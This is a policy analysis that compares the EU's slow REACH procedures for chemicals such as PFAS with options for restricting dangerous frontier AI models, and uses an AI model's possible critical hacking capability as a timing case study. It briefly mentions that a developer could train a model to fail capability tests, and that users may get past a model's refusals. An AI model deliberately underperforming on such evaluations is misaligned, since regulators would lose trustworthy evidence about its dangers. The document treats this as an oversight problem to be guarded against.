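Authorities also lack health data on most PFAS. Halleux reports that such data exist for fewer than 50 of them. This is partly because most PFAS are exempt from registration, either because companies make or import less than a tonne a year or because the substances are polymers, as Boursorama's *La Commission européenne sommée de "désamorcer" les dangers des PFAS* explains. If an authority had to prove that each one was toxic, it would lose most of its cases because REACH never required the necessary tests.

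A chemical industry association told Der Spiegel that authorities should ban only compounds with a proven, uncontrolled risk, and warned of damage to healthcare and the green transition, according to UA.News' *EU auditors criticize slow regulation of persistent chemicals*. Fluoropolymers are the industry's best example. RAC accepted that there is limited evidence that they move through the environment, build up in living things or are toxic. But it also noted that making and disposing of fluoropolymers releases other PFAS, so a stable finished product can still cause pollution.

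Grouping these chemicals seems justified by their persistence, which nearly all of them share, but less so by toxicity, on which most have little data. The five authorities left out a few subgroups that fully degrade, so a broad definition can still make distinctions. Exemptions can answer much of the industry's remaining objection, because they let valuable uses continue without keeping the rest of the group on the market.

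However, the European Court of Auditors found that the EU has started no other new PFAS restrictions since the group proposal, so any delay to that proposal delays all new restrictions on PFAS. The authorities might have done better to begin with clothing, cosmetics and packaging, for which substitutes are often already on sale, and to deal with semiconductors and medical devices separately. Dividing the proposal by use would still have prevented companies from switching to a closely related chemical.

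### What restrictions cost and prevent

The EU adopted 11 restrictions between 2022 and mid-2026, when six more were close to completion. SEAC issued its final opinions on PFAS and chromium(VI) that November, but neither restriction is law yet. The European Environmental Bureau's *Four years later* (2026) argues that the law and the science are already in place and that the delay is in implementation, using lead in ammunition as its example.

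ECHA's estimates suggest that restrictions are usually worthwhile. In a 2021 review of restrictions proposed between 2016 and 2020, ECHA put the costs at about €500 million a year and the health benefits at about €2.1 billion. These forecasts assume that companies obey. A third of member states told the European Court of Auditors that they had made no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025. Actual benefits may therefore be lower, but even half the forecast benefits would be about twice the costs.

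The estimates are harder for persistent substances, because nobody knows how much harm a kilogram will do over the centuries. SEAC therefore often looks at a restriction's cost per kilogram of emissions prevented. A ban that cost €50 million a year and prevented 10 tonnes of emissions a year would cost €5,000 per kilogram. The figure helps officials compare bans, but they still have to judge whether each one is worth the cost.

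A study for the Commission estimated that failing to act on PFAS could cost the EU about €440 billion by 2050, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas celebra dictamen que pide restricción general de PFAS, con exenciones específicas*. Boursorama reports an official estimate that stopping releases at source would save €110 billion by 2040. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that most of the cost would remain even if releases stopped, because so much PFAS is already in soil and water.

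### The Commission's power over AI models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if it suspects a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide the access needed, which can include source code.

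Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission ask a developer to meet its legal duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are formally requests, but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, which might be less than it would earn by keeping its best model on sale.

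The Commission has the burden of proof when it seeks to restrict or recall an AI model, as authorities do for a restriction under REACH. It can require measures against a systemic risk only if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Under the Act, a recall need only be necessary and appropriate, but a court would probably expect at least as much evidence for this harsher step. The Commission may first discuss the problem with the developer and make binding any promises the developer offers. By December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have restricted or recalled any model.

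These powers apply to one developer's model at a time. The AI Act does ban some uses for everyone, such as social scoring and certain kinds of harmful manipulation. But the list of bans is part of the Act itself, so extending it takes new legislation. Under REACH, the Commission and the member states can add a restriction to an annex without amending the rest of the law. A similar annex for AI would let them respond to a danger shared by many models.

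### Restricting a class of models or uses

Suppose ten models are equally good at helping attackers break into computers, and each accounts for a tenth of the misuse. If a regulator bans one and 90% of its misuse moves to the others, total misuse falls by only 1%. Switching models is often much easier than switching chemicals, since a user may only have to change a line of code. Banning a single model therefore makes sense mainly when no other model has the same dangerous ability.

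A restriction on the class might forbid anyone to offer the public a model that scores above a set level on a test of hacking ability, unless the provider verifies its users and blocks attacks. Like the definition of PFAS, it would cover products that do not exist yet. A developer would know the rule before it started training, and a careful company would not lose customers to a rival that ignored the same danger.

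A class of models is harder to define than a class of chemicals. Inspectors can measure the fluorine in a jacket, and under RAC's proposal they could ask the manufacturer to account for any total above 50 parts per million. An AI regulator would have to rely on capability tests, which a developer could train its model to fail. The rule should therefore also cover models derived from one that has exceeded the limit, including copies trained on its output.

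Restricting a use is sometimes simpler than regulating models by capability, because nobody has to agree on how capable each model is. A law could forbid AI agents to order synthetic DNA without a person's approval, whatever model they run on, and suppliers could check for the approval. This would do little about criminals with their own laboratory equipment, but it would prevent accidents and make it harder to get DNA by the easiest route, which is ordering it from a supplier.

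A broad class will include some valuable uses. Security staff, for example, need models that find software flaws so that they can fix the flaws before attackers exploit them. They could have an exemption if access stays limited to people with a legitimate reason for it. The fluoropolymer dispute is relevant because a service that is safe for its customers may still depend on a model that would be dangerous if stolen. An exemption should therefore set conditions on the security of the model's weights as well as the conduct of its users.

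The exemptions proposed for PFAS last far too long to copy for AI. Six months would often be enough, with renewal only if the company shows that it still has no good alternative. For uses that nobody has assessed, the default should depend on whether a mistake can be undone. A service that the developer can switch off could continue while the regulator studies it, but the developer should wait to publish the model's weights.

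### Who should prove the case for a ban

The regulator should have to show that the class as a whole poses an unacceptable risk. A ban affects customers as well as developers, and companies that have followed every rule should not have to justify staying in business. Requiring the regulator to publish its evidence also makes it harder for politicians to ban a product just because it is unpopular or foreign.

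But the regulator should not have to prove the danger of every model. If it tested five randomly chosen models from a class and all five gave serious help with a biological weapon, it could reasonably presume the others would too. Any developer could then seek an exemption by showing that its model did not give such help, or that its safeguards reliably blocked it. This division makes sense because the regulator can compare many models, while each developer knows its own in detail.

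Industry would probably object that the presumption penalizes developers of safe models for the faults of other models. The objection has some force, especially for small developers that can't afford extensive tests. The regulator could reduce the unfairness by running a standard test for free and answering within a few weeks. A developer that refused access to its model would then have no good reason to complain about the presumption.

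For the most dangerous capabilities, an AI law could also copy the short route in Article 68(2). A regulator that had formally found that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon could bar unrestricted public access without a full cost-benefit study. The finding would have to meet a high standard, because it could lead to a ban without that study.

### When nobody can recall the copies

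If a model runs only on its developer's servers, an emergency order can cut off its users within hours. Once the weights are public, the regulator can only slow their spread, by ordering websites to stop distributing them and cloud companies to stop running the model.

Suppose one download in 10,000 goes to someone able and willing to cause a catastrophe with the model. If the regulator stops distribution after 1,000 downloads, there is about a 10% chance that such a person already has a copy. After 30,000 downloads, the chance is about 95%. The real chances may well be higher, because people who want a model for an attack may download it early, and anyone with one copy can make more.

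The regulator therefore most needs the power to act before publication. It could order a developer to withhold a model's weights for 30 days if it had reasonable grounds to suspect a grave hazard. By the end of the 30 days, it would have to produce stronger evidence or let the developer publish. Developers would also have to notify the regulator before publishing a model above the compute threshold, since otherwise it might not learn of the model until downloads had begun.

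Advance notice of a permanent ban can be dangerous for the same reason. REACH gives companies years of warning, which helps them find substitutes. But an AI developer that expected a ban on open weights could publish its weights before the ban took effect. The regulator should be able to stop new releases of the models concerned while it prepares its case, provided it meets a fixed deadline.

Article 129 is a useful pattern for such powers because it lets an authority act at once but requires it to give its reasons immediately and then start the ordinary procedure. The Commission's 60-day review would be acceptable while a model's weights were still secret, since the developer would lose only time, but 60 days would be far too long to wait for a first order if the weights were already spreading.

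Article 129 also allows any member state to act if the Commission is slow. The AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, although national authorities can act against applications built on them. Letting a member state delay publication of a model by a developer based there would add a second safeguard. Blocking downloads only within one country would be of little use, because people elsewhere could still copy and misuse the model.

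Emergency powers are easy to abuse. A government might delay a foreign model to help a domestic one, or keep finding new reasons to extend an order when its evidence is weak. Developers should have quick access to a court. The law should also limit the total length of any delay, because a regulator that could renew a 30-day order indefinitely could ban a model without proving it was dangerous.

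## How long escalation takes, tested on one frontier model

ECHA has three weeks to check that a new registration is complete, and then the company can sell its substance. Authorities take a median of five years and seven months to restrict a substance, counted from the day they announce the plan. A restriction that arrives this late still covers the right product if companies have been selling the same solvent since the 1970s, but an AI model may have several successors before the regulator finishes its dossier.

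### The time each REACH step takes

*The Need for Speed* (Santos, Buonsante and colleagues, 2022) used ECHA's files to time the regulation of 1,109 substances. The EEB, which campaigns for stricter rules, published the study. The medians in the table and the times marked as assumed come from this study. The averages come from the European Commission's *Reply by the Commission to the European Ombudsman's Own initiative inquiry*, which has data up to November 2023.

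| Step | Legal deadline | Observed time |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness check of a registration | 3 weeks | 3 weeks (assumed) |
| Compliance check, until the company supplies the data | None for the whole process | 5 years (assumed) |
| Substance evaluation by a member state | 12 months, not counting the wait for new data | 7 years (assumed) |
| Choosing which control a substance needs | None, since the law doesn't require this step | Median 20 months |
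| Listing as an SVHC | Limits on separate stages only | Median 6 months |
| From ECHA's recommendation to entry in Annex XIV | None for the Commission | Median 23 months |
| RAC and SEAC opinions on an application for authorisation | 10 months for the drafts | Median 13 months |
| Commission's draft decision on the application | 3 months | Average 14.5 months |
| RAC and SEAC opinions on a restriction | 12 months | Median 17 months |
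| Commission's draft restriction | 3 months | Average 9.9 months |
| Whole restriction, from announced plan to taking effect | None for the whole process | Median 67 months |

The study's headline figure is much longer than any of these. It puts the full route to a restriction at 19 years and three months, which is the sum of four rows in months:

60 + 84 + 20 + 67 = 231

Santos and colleagues had no accurate data on how long compliance checking and substance evaluation take, so they assumed 60 and 84 months. These assumptions make up 62% of the total, and the researchers acknowledge that the two steps usually overlap. Many substances also skip one or both. The other 87 months are better supported but probably an underestimate, because the researchers treated every undecided case as if the Commission had decided it on 1 March 2022. These better-supported figures suggest that authorities take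 about seven years from starting to consider controls until a restriction takes effect.

SVHC listing is the exception. It needs no cost-benefit opinion and has the mildest consequences, so companies have less reason to fight it and officials have less reason to hesitate.

### Where the time goes

Some of the delay starts with the companies. Santos and colleagues found that companies never updated 64% of registrations between 2008 and 2017. According to CIRS, ECHA's compliance checks from 2021 to 2025 led to 1,198 decisions demanding 6,693 missing pieces of information, an average of between five and six per decision. Each demand can mean a new study, and an authority trying to prove a hazard has to wait for the result.

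Getting the data doesn't guarantee action. By 2022, member states had finished evaluating 193 of 388 substances. They judged that about half of the 193 needed some kind of control, but only three had been restricted or added to Annex XIV. The evaluation backlog has shrunk since then. From 2021 to 2025, member states published about 24 conclusions a year and took on only about seven new cases.

The scientific committees have become a bottleneck too. In those five years, ECHA received 14 proposed restrictions and the committees completed 11 opinions. They also had to consider the many chromium(VI) applications while their membership was shrinking. In a statement reproduced by Certifico (2026), ECHA called the committees' increased workload a limitation of the current system. The European Outdoor Group's *ECHA*, a summary of the agency's report for outdoor brands, mentions doubts about whether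 the current processes can last.

A single large file can take up much of this capacity. Blue Frog Scientific calculates that the scientific stage of the PFAS restriction took almost five and a half years. RAC's opinion on chromium(VI) was delayed from March to June 2026 because outsiders sent so many complicated comments, according to Eurofins' *Chemicals* (2026). Cutting the consultation would have saved time, but the committees would have known less about how companies use the substances.

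The longest avoidable delays seem to be at the European Commission. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, that the three-month deadline for drafting an authorisation decision had proved "certainly unrealistic". It cited its internal procedures, the complexity of the files and the court rulings on lead chromates and chromium trioxide, after which it had to reassess every pending application. It also asked for substitution plans for seven applications, allowed six months for each, and extended five of these deadlines because of the pandemic.

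These reasons explain part of the delay. But the five quickest draft decisions took 2.9 months on average, so the deadline can be met in some cases. The five slowest took almost three years. National governments typically had a draft for about three weeks before they discussed it, so their reading time explains very little of the delay.

The European Ombudsman criticised both the delay and the lack of transparency. She closed the inquiry in June 2025 with a finding of maladministration and concluded that the Commission had failed to address the problem (European Ombudsman, *Commission fails to address delays in the authorisation procedure for chemicals* (2025)).

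Campaigners found similar delays in restrictions. EEB (2026) checked 22 files on a roadmap that the Commission had published four years earlier and judged 14 of them effectively frozen. *Europe's bold chemical safety drive is on ice* (ClientEarth, 2026) reports that the Commission had made no progress on a third of the files and had missed its three-month deadline on another third, taking two years on average. That average covers only late files, while the Commission's average of 9.9 months covers nearly every restriction since REACH began, including the easy ones, so the two figures are compatible.

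The two groups also estimate that delays on six of the files led to at least 98,355 tonnes of pollution. That number depends on what the restrictions would have prevented if the Commission had acted on time, so it is much less certain than the delays themselves.

### Paying for the work

ECHA earns fees when companies register substances. Its fee income has been lower and harder to predict since the last registration deadline for existing substances in 2018, according to a Commission proposal published by the Council of the EU. Meanwhile, new laws have given the agency more work. ECHA had already asked for a different financing model in its previous five-year review (HBW Insight's *ECHA Underscores Need For New Funding To Improve Functioning Of REACH, CLP*).

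More money alone would not fill the two committees, RAC and SEAC, because national governments nominate their members. The Commission wanted to require each government to nominate two people for each committee. This requirement became one of the most discussed parts of its proposal, according to a Council of the EU note on the negotiations.

In July 2026, governments endorsed a compromise, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It would require each government to nominate one member to each committee and allow up to three more. It would also let ECHA pay members and let the committees adopt some opinions without a full discussion. These changes should help, but a government that is short of toxicologists could still nominate only one person.

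An AI regulator would probably have the same trouble finding experts. Few people can judge whether a model's hacking tests were thorough, and developers can pay them far more than a public agency does. The law should let the regulator recruit and pay its own experts instead of relying on governments to lend them.

### The reform that the Commission dropped

The Commission promised to revise REACH in October 2020. It planned to publish a proposal in 2022, then postponed it to the end of 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Delayed REACH review hurts public health and industry competitiveness, say NGOs*. It had a draft in September 2025, but the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected it. On 27 April 2026, Environment Commissioner Jessika Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal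 (National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026)). By then the Commission had spent five and a half years on the revision, about as long as a typical restriction takes.

The planned changes included a ten-year limit on registrations, which are currently valid indefinitely. A company would have had to renew its registration to stay on the market, which would have given it a regular reason to correct its dossier. The Commission had also planned to require registration of some polymers and to change the procedures for registration and authorisation.

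Roswall argued that reopening REACH would be wrong while companies need legal certainty. The European and German chemical industry associations, Cefic and VCI, supported the decision and had warned about global competition. Campaigners opposed it. Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, counted 93 meetings between Commission members and industry and 14 with civil society. Industry therefore had more access, but the count does not show whether the meetings changed anyone's views.

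The argument about certainty is weaker than it sounds, because a reform that stays pending also creates uncertainty. In 2023, EEB and CHEM Trust argued that the delay was bad for industry's competitiveness as well as for public health. But companies with large investments in existing products had good reason to prefer rules they already knew.

The Commission can still amend the technical annexes to REACH with the member states' approval, without a new law. The annexes list the data required for substances in the lowest tonnage bands, so the Commission could ask for more. Requiring companies to register polymers, or rewriting the authorisation procedure, would mean changing the regulation itself. *National Law Review* cautions that changes to annexes can have large effects.

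An AI law should likewise let the regulator update the parts likely to go out of date, such as the required tests, the scores that trigger duties, the list of dangerous capabilities and the compute threshold. But the original act should contain the regulator's main powers, including the power to suspend a release, make a registration expire and charge developers for checks. Companies will fight harder against such powers once they have products to protect, and the REACH reform shows how long a government can postpone adding them.

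A regulator under political pressure could use the same flexibility to weaken the law quietly. One safeguard would be to let the regulator tighten a test score quickly, but require a public consultation and published evidence before it loosens one. The tighter score would lapse within a year unless the regulator justified it, which would give developers some protection from a mistaken change.

### GPT-6 Astra on the REACH timetable

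On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical capability in hacking, the higher of the company's two levels. It also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model had reached Critical capability. On 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, it began a limited release to selected organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow "over the coming days".

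The table shows what OpenAI or the regulator would have had to do under each duty if an EU law on AI had copied REACH's duties, deadlines and burdens of proof.

| Duty | 7 August: Critical not ruled out | 1 September: Critical confirmed | 3 September: limited release | Who bears the burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | OpenAI has six days left to file, if it wants the full three weeks for the check | OpenAI adds the finding to its file | Release is legal if the file is complete | OpenAI |
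| Evaluation | Regulator can draft an order for more tests | Regulator has better grounds for the order | Release goes ahead during testing | Regulator justifies the order, and OpenAI supplies the tests |
| Listing as a grave hazard | Doubt alone is not enough evidence | Regulator can propose a listing | No listing yet | Regulator |
| Authorisation | Not required | Not required before listing | OpenAI needs no permission | OpenAI, once the duty applies |
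| Restriction | Regulator can announce a plan | Regulator has a stronger case | No limit is in force | Regulator |
| Emergency measure | Possible if a national authority has good grounds | Easier to justify | Could block the release | National authority |

Registration would have come in time but achieved little, because OpenAI could have passed a three-week completeness check with weak tests of the model's hacking ability. If the regulator had needed 60 days to examine the quality of the tests, OpenAI would have had to file by 5 July, a month before it announced its doubts, and the file would have described an unfinished model. A developer should therefore file early and update the file after each important finding, and the regulator should be able to pause the review period if an update substantially changes the evidence.

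Evaluation would have been too slow. If the regulator had started on 7 August and taken the 12 months that REACH allows a member state, it would have finished in August 2027. Astra would have been in use for 11 months by then.

The regulator could have used OpenAI's own confirmation on 1 September as evidence for a listing, which would have left it unusually little to prove. But the fastest SVHC listing that Santos and colleagues found took three months and the median was six, so the listing would have come between December 2026 and March 2027. If the listing had only the immediate effects of one under REACH, OpenAI's main new duty would have been to tell customers about a hazard it had already announced.

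Permission would have come much later. With the median times, and assuming that the regulator recommended the model for authorisation on the day it was listed, the months after 1 September add up to

6 (listing) + 23 (entry in Annex XIV) + 18 (application period) = 47

OpenAI would have needed permission from August 2030 at the earliest. Even if the listing and the entry in Annex XIV had each been as fast as the fastest on record, it would not have needed permission until July 2029. If it had applied in time, it could have carried on without permission until the Commission decided.

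At the median pace, a restriction announced on 1 September 2026 would take effect in April 2032. The legal time limits allow 12 months for the dossier, 12 for the opinions and three for the Commission's draft, so the steps before the vote could last until December 2028.

Only the emergency clause, Article 129 of REACH, would have been fast enough. A national authority could have blocked the release on 7 August if OpenAI's statement and any other evidence gave it good enough grounds, and the Commission would have had until 6 October to approve or reverse the block. According to the European Commission's page on restrictions, member states have used this clause only twice. A law that relied on it for every new frontier model would turn an exception into the normal procedure.

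None of these measures would have addressed the danger before 7 August. OpenAI was already running Astra internally, and it had to test the model's hacking ability before it could suspect that the ability was Critical. Only the pre-training notice proposed earlier would have covered that period.

### One restriction, 22 leading models

How often the leading model changes depends on the measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, recorded at least three leaders on its newest test between March and September 2026, or about one every three months. On Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, Astra shared the lead with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 7 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and it led the index by the end of the month.

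At one new leader every three months, the number of leaders during a median restriction is

67 / 3 ≈ 22

If the lead changed only twice a year, there would still be about 11 leaders. In the 27 months that the law allows before a vote, there would be nine leaders at the faster rate and four or five at the slower one.

An AI restriction might move faster than a chemical one, because the regulator would deal with fewer companies and wouldn't have to wait for animal studies. But it would need to move about 22 times as fast to finish within three months, and a regulator probably could not do that and still consult the public, get two scientific opinions and hold a vote.

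A restriction on a class of models is less vulnerable to this problem than a ban on one model because it also covers successors, but its details can still go out of date. If the regulator set a hacking score in 2026 to identify the few most dangerous models, ordinary models might exceed it by 2032, while the best attackers might rely on abilities the test never measured. This is a strong reason to put the score in an annex.

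### Faster duties and what they cost

Acting before the evidence is complete means delaying some harmless models. Suppose developers produce 50 frontier models a year, of which five are dangerous. A screening test flags four of the dangerous models and nine of the 45 harmless ones. The table shows how much wrongful delay each of four remedies would cause. All the numbers are invented.

| Remedy | Harmless models delayed | Total wrongful delay in a year |
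|---|---|---|
| Duties that start automatically, with two weeks to put safeguards in place | 9 | 9 × 14 = 126 days |
| A 60-day limit on wide release while the regulator assesses the evidence | 9 | 9 × 60 = 540 days |
| Permissions that expire every six months, if one renewal in six is a month late | 3 | 3 × 30 = 90 days |
| Fees that fund checking | None directly | 0 days |

Automatic duties save the most time, because nobody has to make a decision before they begin. Santos and colleagues proposed that a substance on REACH's Candidate List should move to Annex XIV automatically if the Commission took no decision within six months. Similarly, an AI law could require a developer whose model reached a set score to immediately strengthen security for its weights, contain its testing and report to the regulator. These duties would have applied to Astra by 7 August if the law had treated an unresolved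 doubt as a trigger. They might have changed little for OpenAI, which was already tightening its controls, but a less careful developer would have had to do the same.

A trigger that depended on the developer's own announcement would discourage honesty. OpenAI could have avoided the duties by saying nothing until September. The trigger should therefore be a required test, and skipping the test should also trigger the duties. A developer that thinks its model was wrongly flagged should be able to get a second test within days.

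An interim limit goes further because it holds back the release. If a 60-day limit had started on 7 August, it would have delayed Astra's release by 33 days, until 6 October. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 during that period, so OpenAI could have lost customers even if its safeguards were good. A narrower limit would have done less damage by letting OpenAI release a version that refused advanced hacking requests while the regulator tested how easily users could get past the refusals. The regulator should also apply the same test to rival models, so that companies aren't put at a disadvantage for being candid.

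The cost of an interim limit depends mainly on how fast the regulator works. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost €200 million, or about €2.2 million a day. At that rate, the 540 days in the table would cost about €1.2 billion a year, which would be worthwhile if the limit prevented one €10 billion loss every eight years. If each assessment took 14.5 months, like the Commission's draft authorisation decisions, the nine harmless models would lose about 3,970 days in total. That would cost nearly €9 billion, and the limit would have to prevent a €10 billion loss almost every year to be worthwhile.

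An interim limit, like the 30-day order suggested earlier for open weights, should therefore lapse on a fixed date unless the regulator produces stronger evidence. Some dangerous models would go unrestricted when the regulator was late.

Expiring permissions work differently because the model is already in use. Under REACH, a company with a pending application often gains from delay. If its permission ran out on a fixed date, it would have a reason to send good evidence early. Santos and colleagues would go further and treat the Commission's silence on an application as a refusal. At its average pace, the Commission would then have refused most applicants simply by being late, however good their evidence.

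A better rule for AI would extend an expired permission for a month if the developer had filed a complete renewal on time, but allow no new users until the regulator decided. That would remove most of the 90 days of wrongful delay in the table. A dangerous model would get the extra month too, but no new users would be exposed to it. A developer that filed late or left out a required test would lose its permission.

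Fees delay a model only if a small developer can't afford them, and they can shorten every other delay. In this example, the regulator has 13 flagged models to assess each year. If it had staff for only ten, three would be left over each year, and after four years a newly flagged model would wait more than a year behind 12 others. If an assessment costs €1 million, a yearly levy averaging €60,000 on each of the 50 models would pay for the three extra assessments.

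The levy should rise with revenue, so that it doesn't stop a small company from releasing a harmless model. It should be annual, because a one-off registration fee would leave the regulator, like ECHA, with work that continues after its income has fallen. It shouldn't depend on how many permissions the regulator grants, since that would give the regulator a financial reason to approve them.
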